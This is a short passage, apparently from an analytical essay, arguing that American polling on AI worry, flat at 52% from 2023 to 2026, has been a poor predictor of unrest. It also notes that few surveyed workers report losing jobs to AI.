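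Worry about AI has also been a poor predictor of unrest. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, McClain and Park report, and it was still 52% in 2026, so people can evidently stay worried for years without rebelling. They might react differently to losing their own livelihoods. The best people to ask are those who have already lost theirs, but few polls include enough of them. In Dixon's survey, only about 38 workers said they had lost a job to AI.
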